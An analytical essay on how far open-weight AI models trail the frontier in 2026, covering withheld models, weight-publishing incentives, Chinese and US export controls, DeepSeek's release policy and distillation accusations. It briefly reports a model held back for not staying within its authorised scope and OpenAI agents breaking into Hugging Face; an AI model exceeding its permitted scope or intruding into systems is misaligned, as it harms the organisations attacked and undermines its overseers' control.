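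OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra internally for at least 27 days before its rollout. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported OpenAI's warning that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the unreleased model. AFP reported the start of its rollout on 3 September, initially to selected customers. The internal period was probably much longer than 27 days, since OpenAI must have trained and tested the model before it could issue the warning.

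In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. While a developer withholds a model, its best internal models can move further ahead of the public ones every month, even if open developers keep pace with everything on sale.

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many of the results came with proofs that a computer can verify, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Outsiders could check the results, but they could not give the model other problems or compare it with an open model. Similarly, Epoch lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and has no overall score for it.

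Governments can also change the public frontier. The American government tried to limit Fable to American citizens, so nobody could use it for three weeks, according to Hindustan Times. During that time, the gap between open models and the best closed model on sale narrowed, although no open model had improved.

### What outsiders cannot measure

Outsiders usually do not know when a developer first had a given capability. An announcement, such as the one for o3, gives only the latest possible date, and the developer may have used an earlier version for months. Even the developer might struggle to name one date, because a model improves during training and staff may use several versions before release.

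Outsiders cannot run their own tests on most unreleased models either. Government agencies sometimes have better access, as CAISI did with Mythos Preview. CAISI also tested the closed models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary users cannot do. Its scores therefore measure what the closed models can do, and customers may get less help from them with sensitive work.

The same uncertainty applies to Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. Outsiders can sometimes see how long these companies wait before publishing a model, but not what they have in training. If an open developer has stopped publishing its best work, its published models will make it look further behind than it is.

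### Comparison with the lag in *AI 2027*

According to Scott Alexander, *AI 2027* put open models a year or two behind. That was too long as an estimate of public lag, since every estimate for 2026 is below a year, including the eight to ten months on private benchmarks.

The claim holds up better as a statement about internal lag. Adding one to four months in-house, as with GPT-6 Astra and o3, to public lags of four to ten months gives an internal lag of roughly 5 to 14 months. The sum is crude because the two parts come from different models and the in-house times are minimums. Still, a year is plausible if the private benchmarks are the better guide to real ability.

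Kokotajlo guessed that an open equivalent of OpenBrain's February 2027 model would arrive in 2028, which implies an internal lag of roughly 11 to 22 months. The lower end is consistent with the longer estimates for 2026. The upper end would require leading developers to hold back their models for much longer than OpenAI held back o3, or open developers to fall further behind. For example, if the public lag were six months, an internal lag of 22 months would mean that the leader kept its model in-house for 16 months.

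## Whether developers will keep publishing near-frontier weights

Open models stay within months of the public frontier only if capable developers keep publishing weights. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander gave a reason they might stop. He expected AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioweapons did, because AI was improving especially fast at programming, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expected governments to then step in, and companies like Meta and DeepSeek to come under pressure to hold back releases until they were sure nobody could jailbreak the models into hacking. If that assurance was hard to give, open models would fall further behind.

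By December 2026, developers faced pressure to stop publishing near-frontier weights, mostly because of concerns about hacking, as Alexander had predicted. Most of the leading open developers were still publishing them.

### Why developers publish

A company with the second-best model can't charge much for it, but publishing the weights can put pressure on the leader's prices. Once the weights are public, any firm with servers can sell access to the model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* describes how competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Closed rivals then have to justify charging more. This motive weakens as a follower catches up, because a company with one of the best models gives up more revenue by publishing its weights.

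Publishing weights also attracts developers, who build products on a model and then tend to stay with it. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones, and Hugging Face users have made more than 151,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese laboratories' models handled more than 45% of the weekly volume by April 2026. OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch models, so this figure overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. Companies will probably keep wanting to attract developers, but they can do much of that with smaller or older models, so this motive is a better reason to expect some open releases than near-frontier ones.

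Companies that sell chips or cloud services profit when customers run models, whoever trained them. Their incentive to support open weights grows with capability, since stronger models attract more users and usually need more hardware. Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Microsoft signed a letter defending open weights in July 2026. However, most of these companies don't train the leading open models, so they can encourage publication but not guarantee it. Even Alibaba, which trains models, rents out computing power and designs chips, withheld the weights of its flagship model in November.

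National standing is the least stable motive for publishing weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with earning Chinese companies trust, brand recognition and users worldwide, at the cost of revenue. A government gains influence when other countries build on its companies' models, and that influence grows as the models improve. But the government may come to see the best models as military or economic assets and want to keep them at home. The Centre for Future Generations used this change of mind to explain why China publishes weights in one of the Centre's scenarios and stops in another.

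### Why they stop

The clearest cost of publishing weights is lost revenue. When Moonshot publishes a model, a cloud company can sell it without paying to train it. Moonshot recovers some of this money through its licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a company that sells access to the model and earns more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must display the model's name. Most users can still modify and redistribute the model freely. Such licences could keep publication affordable for longer if Moonshot can enforce them abroad.

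Training costs make the revenue problem worse. The more a company spends on a model, the more it has to earn back, and its investors may be less willing to let it give the model away. Alibaba announced in September 2026 that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Alibaba's November flagship has 2.4 trillion. The leading American companies don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear that rivals would use them for distillation, according to the Manhattan Institute.

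Legal liability should also matter more as models become more dangerous. A developer can't fix or withdraw a model after release, so a court or an insurer would have to judge the developer mainly on what it did beforehand. That gives developers a reason to test more carefully and keep records and, at some level of risk, a reason not to publish.

State security differs from the other reasons to withhold weights because a company can't choose to publish despite it. A government can forbid even a profitable release, and one order can stop many developers at once.

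### What companies did between August 2025 and November 2026

OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 show how a company can win developers while keeping its best products closed.

Meta changed course twice in 2026. It had published Llama's weights for years, but in April it kept those of Llama's successor, Muse Spark, private. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes a statement, apparently Meta's, that the model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". In August Meta released a smaller open model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2. It did so on 15 October, as PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms. The open version, Muse Spark Open, has 816 billion parameters.

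According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), Meta gave the open version extra safety training and said the model had passed release criteria drawn from the company's own safety framework. Meta was therefore willing to publish a version of Muse Spark six months after the model's closed launch, which is evidence that a closed launch need not end a company's open releases. It is weaker evidence about near-frontier weights, because the title of Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) compares the model only with other American open-weight models.

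Moonshot has been the most consistent publisher near the frontier. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, promised the weights, and published them on 4 November. These delays of 11 and 12 days hardly matter next to a lag of several months. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, close to the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. However, composite scores from November put it much further behind the best closed models.

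Moonshot weakened the model before publishing it by removing cybersecurity data from the training set. It reports that K3.1 Pro still solves 81% of the problems in a demanding hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without the restriction, so the published model fails twice as many. Users could try to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning, though the filtering makes that harder.

Other Chinese companies made similar changes. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. It also reports that Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3 for security risks and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights. It dates the release of the weights to August, but EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3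 Weights Go Public* (2026) still treats it as news in late October.

Alibaba went furthest. Unlike earlier Qwen flagships, Qwen4-Max launched without open weights on 16 November (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). The company promised smaller models from the same series soon, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

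| Date | Model | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | Published; OpenAI's stronger models stayed closed |
| April 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark | Withheld |
| 27 July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Published 11 days after launch |
| August 2026 | Meta's Muse Glimmer | Published; a smaller model |
| August 2026, according to Ding and Anderson | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Published after a security review |
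| 15 October 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 | Published as promised, with extra safety training |
| 4 November 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | Published as promised, with less hacking data in its training |
| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen4-Max | Withheld; Alibaba promised smaller open versions |

It is unclear why Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max's weights. Ding and Anderson count the decision as a response to cyber risk, and Alibaba did add new security measures. But the company also claimed that the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and withholding weights becomes profitable when a model is that competitive. Its 2.4 trillion parameters would also have brought it under export rules that the Chinese government had proposed a month earlier. Those rules can't be the whole explanation, since Moonshot had just published a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

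### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing

DeepSeek, one of the two companies Alexander named, published a policy on 3 December 2026 stating when it would withhold weights. It took the document off its website the next day, so *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), describes the policy from copies that readers had saved. The withdrawal makes it unclear whether DeepSeek considers itself bound by the policy.

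The document begins by reaffirming DeepSeek's commitment to open weights. It then requires the company to test every model intended for publication without the filters that protect its online service. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the model with its competitors and gives it a level:

- At L1 the model is weaker than the best existing open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after the usual evaluation.
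- An L2 model equals or beats the best open-weight model but is weaker than the frontier models in that area. DeepSeek must first analyse whether publishing it could cross a "red line", a limit on acceptable risk. Inc. Russia adds that the company's ethics committee must approve the release, which may happen in stages.
- At L3 the model equals or beats the frontier reference model in at least one area. DeepSeek may publish it only if the analysis shows a sufficient margin of safety. Otherwise it can delay the release, limit some abilities or substitute another version.

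A model's level depends on what other companies have published. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a cyber test and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model drops to L1 and needs no red-line analysis, although it is as dangerous as before. DeepSeek could argue that a weaker model adds little risk once a stronger one is available. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer used the same rule, the least cautious one would set the standard for all of them.

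L3, the strictest rule, should also rarely apply while DeepSeek trails the frontier by months, so it will matter mostly if the company catches up. The analysis required at L2 matters sooner, and its effect depends on where DeepSeek draws the red lines and how honestly it applies them. The company keeps the record of its safety margin internally, and 观察者网 asks how much of its evaluations outsiders will ever see.

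The policy allows DeepSeek to sell access to a model whose weights it withholds. When a model reaches L3, DeepSeek therefore has both a safety reason and a financial reason to withhold the weights. A company that wants to start charging for its best model can cite its safety policy, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason decided it.

### China encourages publication and prepares to control it

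On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech he warned about how fast AI was advancing, according to The Wire China (2026).

The warning became a proposal on 16 October, when the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of technologies that companies would need permission to export. It covers 23 AI technologies and would ban the export of some cyber tools, including those that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Companies would need a licence to export large models, and the draft specifically includes the models' weights.

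ChinaTalk interprets the draft as covering any large model that meets at least one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a "globally leading" level, which the ministries define as ranking in the world's top ten. The Straits Times interprets the parameter test more narrowly, as applying only to models trained on "important data", a legal category of information that could endanger national security or the economy if leaked.

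No released Chinese model had reached the 10²⁶ FLOP limit by 20 October, and the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵. If Chinese training runs tripled in size each year, the largest would cross the limit in about a year and a half. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already exceeded the limit of 2 trillion parameters, but a company could stay below it by designing a slightly smaller model. The top-ten test would be harder to avoid, because the list can rank models by performance, usage, safety or training efficiency. As ChinaTalk points out, the draft doesn't say whose rankings count.

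Whether this ends open releases depends on how the ministries treat publication. Technology that is already public is exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish before the rules become final. The government has promised simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for exports of open-source AI. Automatic licences would mostly give Beijing a list of what its companies are publishing, but if officials can refuse a licence, Beijing could block the release of near-frontier open models.

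The draft also required companies to register covered exports from the day it appeared. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing weights. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro during this period, so the registration requirement was not a ban in practice. The public consultation ran until 15 November (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

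Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees the hacking ability of Chinese models as a strategic asset. In July, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had told the newspaper Dawn that China would not want models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos to be open either. The draft supports both views, but a stronger test will come when a Chinese company has such a model and asks to publish it.

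### American policy has been harder on closed models

In June 2026 the American government restricted closed models first. It ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and soon after, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6. Dawn reports that these steps increased interest in open models, which no government can switch off. It also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. Most of that period came before the order, so price probably explains more of the fall than politics does.

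American export law has so far been lenient towards published weights. A January 2025 rule controlled the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights. The Commerce Department's reason, quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The rule had the same threshold as the Chinese draft, 10²⁶ FLOP, but it let a company avoid control by publishing its weights, whereas the Chinese draft may require a licence to publish them. The US government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

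The US government has more leverage over Chinese developers than over their models. The Straits Times mentions possible sanctions, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Sanctions could cut a company off from American customers and cloud services, which would reduce what it gains by publishing, but they couldn't remove copies that Americans had already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. Similarly, the government's CAISI examined GLM-5.2 after Z.ai had published it, so the results could inform users but not prevent the release.

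On 24 July 2026, more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, defended open weights in Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They accept that open weights carry real risks but oppose prohibition. Their best argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models under their own control. They add that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

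An incident that month supports them. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on the leading closed models stopped Hugging Face's staff from using them to analyse the attack. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute. The case shows that defenders need reliable access to capable models, but not that everyone does, since a closed provider could approve trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview.

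Anthropic did not sign the letter, but by 28 July it had come out against blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The company also wants to restrict Chinese access to computing power and stop the distillation of American models. These policies would keep publication legal but make it harder for the most important publishers to get near the frontier.

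The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government restrictions now threaten innovation and liberty more than open models threaten security. In the United States, the First Amendment may protect developers who publish weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. A licensing law would therefore probably face a court challenge, and developers could keep releasing near-frontier weights while the case went on.

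The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against security threats such as theft and distillation. In return, the laboratories would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around future American releases, which are now voluntary and irregular.

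This has an important advantage over DeepSeek's policy, because someone outside the company would judge the risk. But the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of little use to companies that want to copy the laboratories' best work. The Manhattan Institute admits that few models may meet all three conditions. As frontier models become more dangerous, the evaluators would presumably reject more near-frontier models, and the scheduled releases would fall further behind the frontier.

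### How Alexander's forecast has held up

Alexander was right about the order of events. Companies and governments responded to hacking ability, and Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba changed their models or release plans within about a month. He was also right to single out DeepSeek, which at least drafted a policy for withholding weights.

He expected developers to wait until they were sure that nobody could make their models hack, but they have not waited. Moonshot published a model that still solves four-fifths of a hard set of hacking problems, and Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that no existing method can remove a model's risks completely. Ding and Anderson also mention that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, but the releases continued. Meta did the opposite of what he predicted, moving from a closed model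 in April to an open one in October.

The strongest defence of Alexander's forecast is that its main condition, that AI has mastered cyberwarfare, has not yet been met. The open models of late 2026 are good at hacking, but they remain weaker than the best closed models, according to their developers and government tests. If developers already remove hacking data and draft policies for withholding weights at this level, they may well stop publishing their flagships when those models reach the level of Mythos.

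### What would stop releases, and whether one defector is enough

Near-frontier publication would fall most if China refused licences, because that would affect Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba together. Refusal becomes more likely if Beijing concludes that AI will decide military power, or if someone uses a Chinese open model in an attack on China. Commercial success would stop releases more gradually, as each company found that its best model was worth more closed. Rising training costs would also encourage companies to keep their models closed. A disaster traced to an open model could stop releases in several countries at once, but it would have to be much worse than the attacks reported so far.

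Near-frontier weights will remain available as long as one developer near the frontier publishes them, since anyone can copy its model. Having several publishers makes this less secure than it appears, because most of the best ones answer to the Chinese government. Suppose that four Chinese companies and Meta each have a 50% chance of stopping within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 1 in 32, or about 3%. If Beijing decides for all four Chinese companies, with the same 50% chance of stopping them, it rises to 1 in 4.

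A developer that keeps publishing after the others stop must also be able to build near-frontier models. Mistral would probably continue if the American and Chinese companies stopped, and Consensus Drift calls it the closest thing to a frontier-class open-weight laboratory outside those two countries. But Mistral, or any other lone publisher, would have to pay for the most expensive training runs without the published weights and methods that open developers now take from one another. The Manhattan Institute notes that some of the largest American open releases of 2026 are built on Chinese models. With only one publisher left, open models could keep improving while their lag behind the frontier grew from months to years.

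At least one near-frontier developer will probably keep publishing weights for the next year or so. Moonshot published its flagship in November under the draft rules, and Meta has returned to open releases. The published models will probably differ more and more from their developers' best models, as developers remove hacking data and withhold some flagships, releasing smaller versions instead. A scenario in which near-frontier releases end in 2027 or 2028 is still plausible, but it should name the government order or commercial change that ends them.

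## How capability spreads without open release

If every developer stopped publishing near-frontier weights, followers would still have four ways to catch up with a leader. They could steal its weights, learn its research secrets from its staff, train their own models on the answers of the leader's model (distillation), or work out the same methods independently. The number of followers in a scenario depends on which of these routes the writer includes.

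| Channel | What a follower gets | How soon | Who can use it | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A finished model | Possibly within weeks, plus the time to get it running | States with strong intelligence services and many chips | Tighter security |
| Leaked ideas | A method, without a model | As soon as someone talks, plus training time | Developers that already train large models | Security clearances, secrecy within the company, surveillance of staff |
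| Distillation | Answers to train on | From the day a model goes on sale | Developers with a good model of their own and access to the leader's | Closing accounts, hiding the model's reasoning, keeping the model in-house |
| Rediscovery | A method, and experience in making it work | About four months in the case of o1-preview | Developers with strong researchers and enough chips | A shortage of chips |

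### Stolen weights

A follower can get the leader's finished model only by stealing it. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders expect only one chance to do this, because OpenBrain would tighten its security afterwards. In mid-2026 they must choose between stealing Agent-1, which could make their research nearly 50% faster, and waiting for a better model. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress.

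DeepCent then has to get the model running efficiently on its own chips. By August it has deployed Agent-2 and is training it further, but it moves at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it lacks computing power. DeepCent's progress multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25. If computing power grows at the normal rate for both, DeepCent's overall progress is 5.5 times as fast as normal and OpenBrain's is 13 times, which is also a ratio of roughly one to two.

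Stolen weights also go out of date. OpenBrain has Agent-3 in March, a month after the theft, and Agent-4 in September. Once China loses its last spy in August, DeepCent has to train its own models. The theft provokes the American government to add military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and launch cyberattacks on DeepCent, though the attacks do no serious immediate damage.

Nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of frontier weights by December 2025, so there is no real case to compare with this scenario. Its most convincing part is the shortage of chips. A thief with half the leader's computing power can run only about half as many copies of the same model, and has less left over for experiments.

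### Leaked ideas and rediscovered ones

Research secrets spread more easily than model weights. In AI 2027, Agent-2's weights fill several terabytes, but many of OpenBrain's research secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation, and its employees go to parties and share houses with people from other AI companies. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect Chinese intelligence to have collected such secrets for years before stealing any weights.

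Ideas help only those who can use them to train a large model. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent can use stolen secrets immediately, but Russia gains little from them because it has no notable AGI project.

Stopping leaks requires intrusive measures. OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense requires everyone working on its models to get a security clearance, and the company sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and people with suspect political views. One spy still remains until the government wiretaps employees in August. Losing staff does OpenBrain little harm because AIs do most of the research by then. It would do much more harm to a company that still depended on its human researchers.

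Ideas also spread legally when researchers change jobs, as in the Centre for Future Generations' scenario *Decentralised Mayhem*. Outsiders often can't tell whether a follower learned a method from a new hire or worked it out independently. DeepSeek's R1 is the clearest case of rediscovery, since the company had already published the algorithm it used. In *AI 2027*, the trailing American companies take about six months to approach OpenBrain's automated coder, but the story doesn't specify how.

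A leader can't stop other researchers from having the same idea, but it can give them fewer hints. A shortage of chips can keep them from testing their ideas, although it also encourages them to look for methods that need fewer chips. In November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company claims that a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

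### The accusations of distillation

To distil a competitor's model, a developer sends it many questions about the skill it wants to copy, then fine-tunes its own model on the answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work or invent practice tasks, and use these for reinforcement learning. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling someone else's model without permission is disputed.

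In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and MiniMax for over 13 million. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it says the developers gained access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. It traced the traffic to the three companies using network addresses and other account data, and says it has high confidence in the result. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

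Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In June it told two American senators that people linked to Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September it accused seven Chinese developers. It counted more than 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the replies as its own model's. A developer may also be able to distil a model without an account. SenseTime, another of the seven, allegedly trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, according to The Free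 Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders can't check its account data, but it isn't the only accuser. The FBI and two other American security agencies named six Chinese companies in an alert on 8 September, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents and company documents and also concluded that Chinese models learn from American models' answers. China's Commerce Ministry says the American government's accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

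Together, these accounts make it likely that several Chinese developers have trained on American models' answers. They do not establish how much this training contributed to any particular model, which is the main point in dispute over Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios cited government information when he accused Moonshot on 22 July of distilling Fable for K3. He also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*. Chow (2026) points out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

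Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that some experts doubted Fable could have been K3's main source, because the two models launched so close together. Fable had also returned only about two weeks before K3's launch, after the US restrictions in June. Moonshot could have used Fable for some late fine-tuning, or older Claude models for longer, but it could hardly have built a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from Fable's answers in that time.

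### How much a copied model learns

DeepSeek's experiments with R1 give one measurement of how much capability distillation transfers. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions, and it reached about nine-tenths of R1's score on competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone had achieved a much lower score at that size.

This probably overstates what a competitor can get from a closed model. DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, whereas developers of closed models try to hide their models' reasoning. Competition mathematics is also a narrow skill, and its problems have clear answers. A developer that wants a model to carry out long projects needs examples of whole projects, including how the stronger model recovers from its mistakes.

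The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer benefited from them. DeepSeek made R1 by fine-tuning V3-Base on about 800,000 examples, so even the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it in February could have been useful. MiniMax allegedly had more than 80 times as many, yet the leading Chinese open models in the 2026 tests came from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so those developers' own research, data and chips must have mattered a great deal.

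A closed model can also help a follower do AI research. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to develop training infrastructure and to research model designs, according to Infobae. In *AI 2027*, the leader pulls away because its AI speeds up its research, but a follower that can use the leader's public model gets some of the same help.

### One rival or many

If capability spreads only through theft, a scenario usually becomes a race between two powers. Few states could steal a frontier model, and fewer have enough chips to make full use of it. A successful thief also has good reason to keep the model from everyone else. In *AI 2027*, China steals a model, Russia tries and fails, and no other country comes close to OpenBrain.

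Many more developers can use distillation and rediscovery. In a September report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi, of copying the same family of models within a few months. A scenario that includes these channels should therefore have many followers, most of them some months behind the public frontier. If even one follower publishes its weights, people who could never have distilled a model themselves can use that one.

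Another reason *AI 2027* has one Chinese follower is that the government merges the country's best researchers into a single project. That could happen, but it wouldn't stop American or European companies from distilling OpenBrain's models. In the story, the trailing American companies catch up with OpenBrain's earlier models but fall too far behind to compete as OpenBrain speeds up.

### Models that stay in-house

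A company that keeps its best model in-house also prevents competitors from distilling it. They can still distill its older public models, but those contain little of what it has learned since. Competitors also take longer to rediscover its methods, because they see less of what works. Only theft and leaks give them direct access to the company's latest work, and both favour states with good intelligence services.

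The two-power race in *AI 2027* is therefore easier to defend from January 2027, when OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, until July, when it releases Agent-3-mini, a model better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Any company with an account could start training on Agent-3-mini's answers that day and also use it for AI research, but the story doesn't include this. OpenBrain may be moving too fast by then for it to matter, but there would probably be more capable followers in the autumn of 2027 than the story shows.

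A developer that keeps a model in-house gives up the revenue from selling it. A compromise is to sell access only to approved customers, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview. The developer then has fewer accounts to monitor, though a customer could still pass the model's answers on to others.

### The restrictions of late 2026

In the second half of 2026, American companies and the American government made catching up harder by protecting the models' answers and restricting the chips that Chinese developers can rent.

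Anthropic had described its defences in February. It looks for signs of distillation, such as thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, and shares what it finds with other companies. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. These defences seem to have had some effect. Infobae reported that Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, found the model too well protected and turned to Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was about four months older, so even a perfect copy would have been that far behind Fable.

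Closed developers also hide their models' chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. This reasoning is valuable training material because it shows how to solve a problem, not just the answer. Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is now struggling with this obstacle. However, hidden reasoning did not stop DeepSeek from training R1.

When one company makes its models harder to distil, distillers can turn to another company's models. The Business Times cites a person familiar with Moonshot as saying that it has begun distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. Meta also published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in October, so anyone can run that model on their own chips and train on its answers without Meta noticing.

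The new limit on chips closes a gap in US export controls, which already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but let them rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Since 19 November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world has needed a licence to give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power from covered chips. The limit equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and data centres that share work count as one, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, except for qualifying American companies.

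The limit leaves room to improve an existing model but not to train a new flagship from scratch. On 750 comparable chips, the extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3-Base into R1 would take about eight days, and training V3 itself would take about five months. The largest Chinese run known by October 2026 used about seven times as much computing power as V3's and would take almost three years on the same chips.

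Kyle Chan of Brookings makes a similar distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects defences against distillation to slow the updates companies release between flagship models, and the chip rule to have a major effect on the flagships. The government will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect also depends on how many it grants. A court could also weaken the rule. WilmerHale notes that the department had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

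### Whether the restrictions are widening the gap

The strongest evidence that they are comes from a Reuters report in The Business Times, based on unnamed insiders. Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of better defences against distillation. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Companies may prefer to blame foreign restrictions for their delays, but Moonshot has also given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to another report the newspaper cites.

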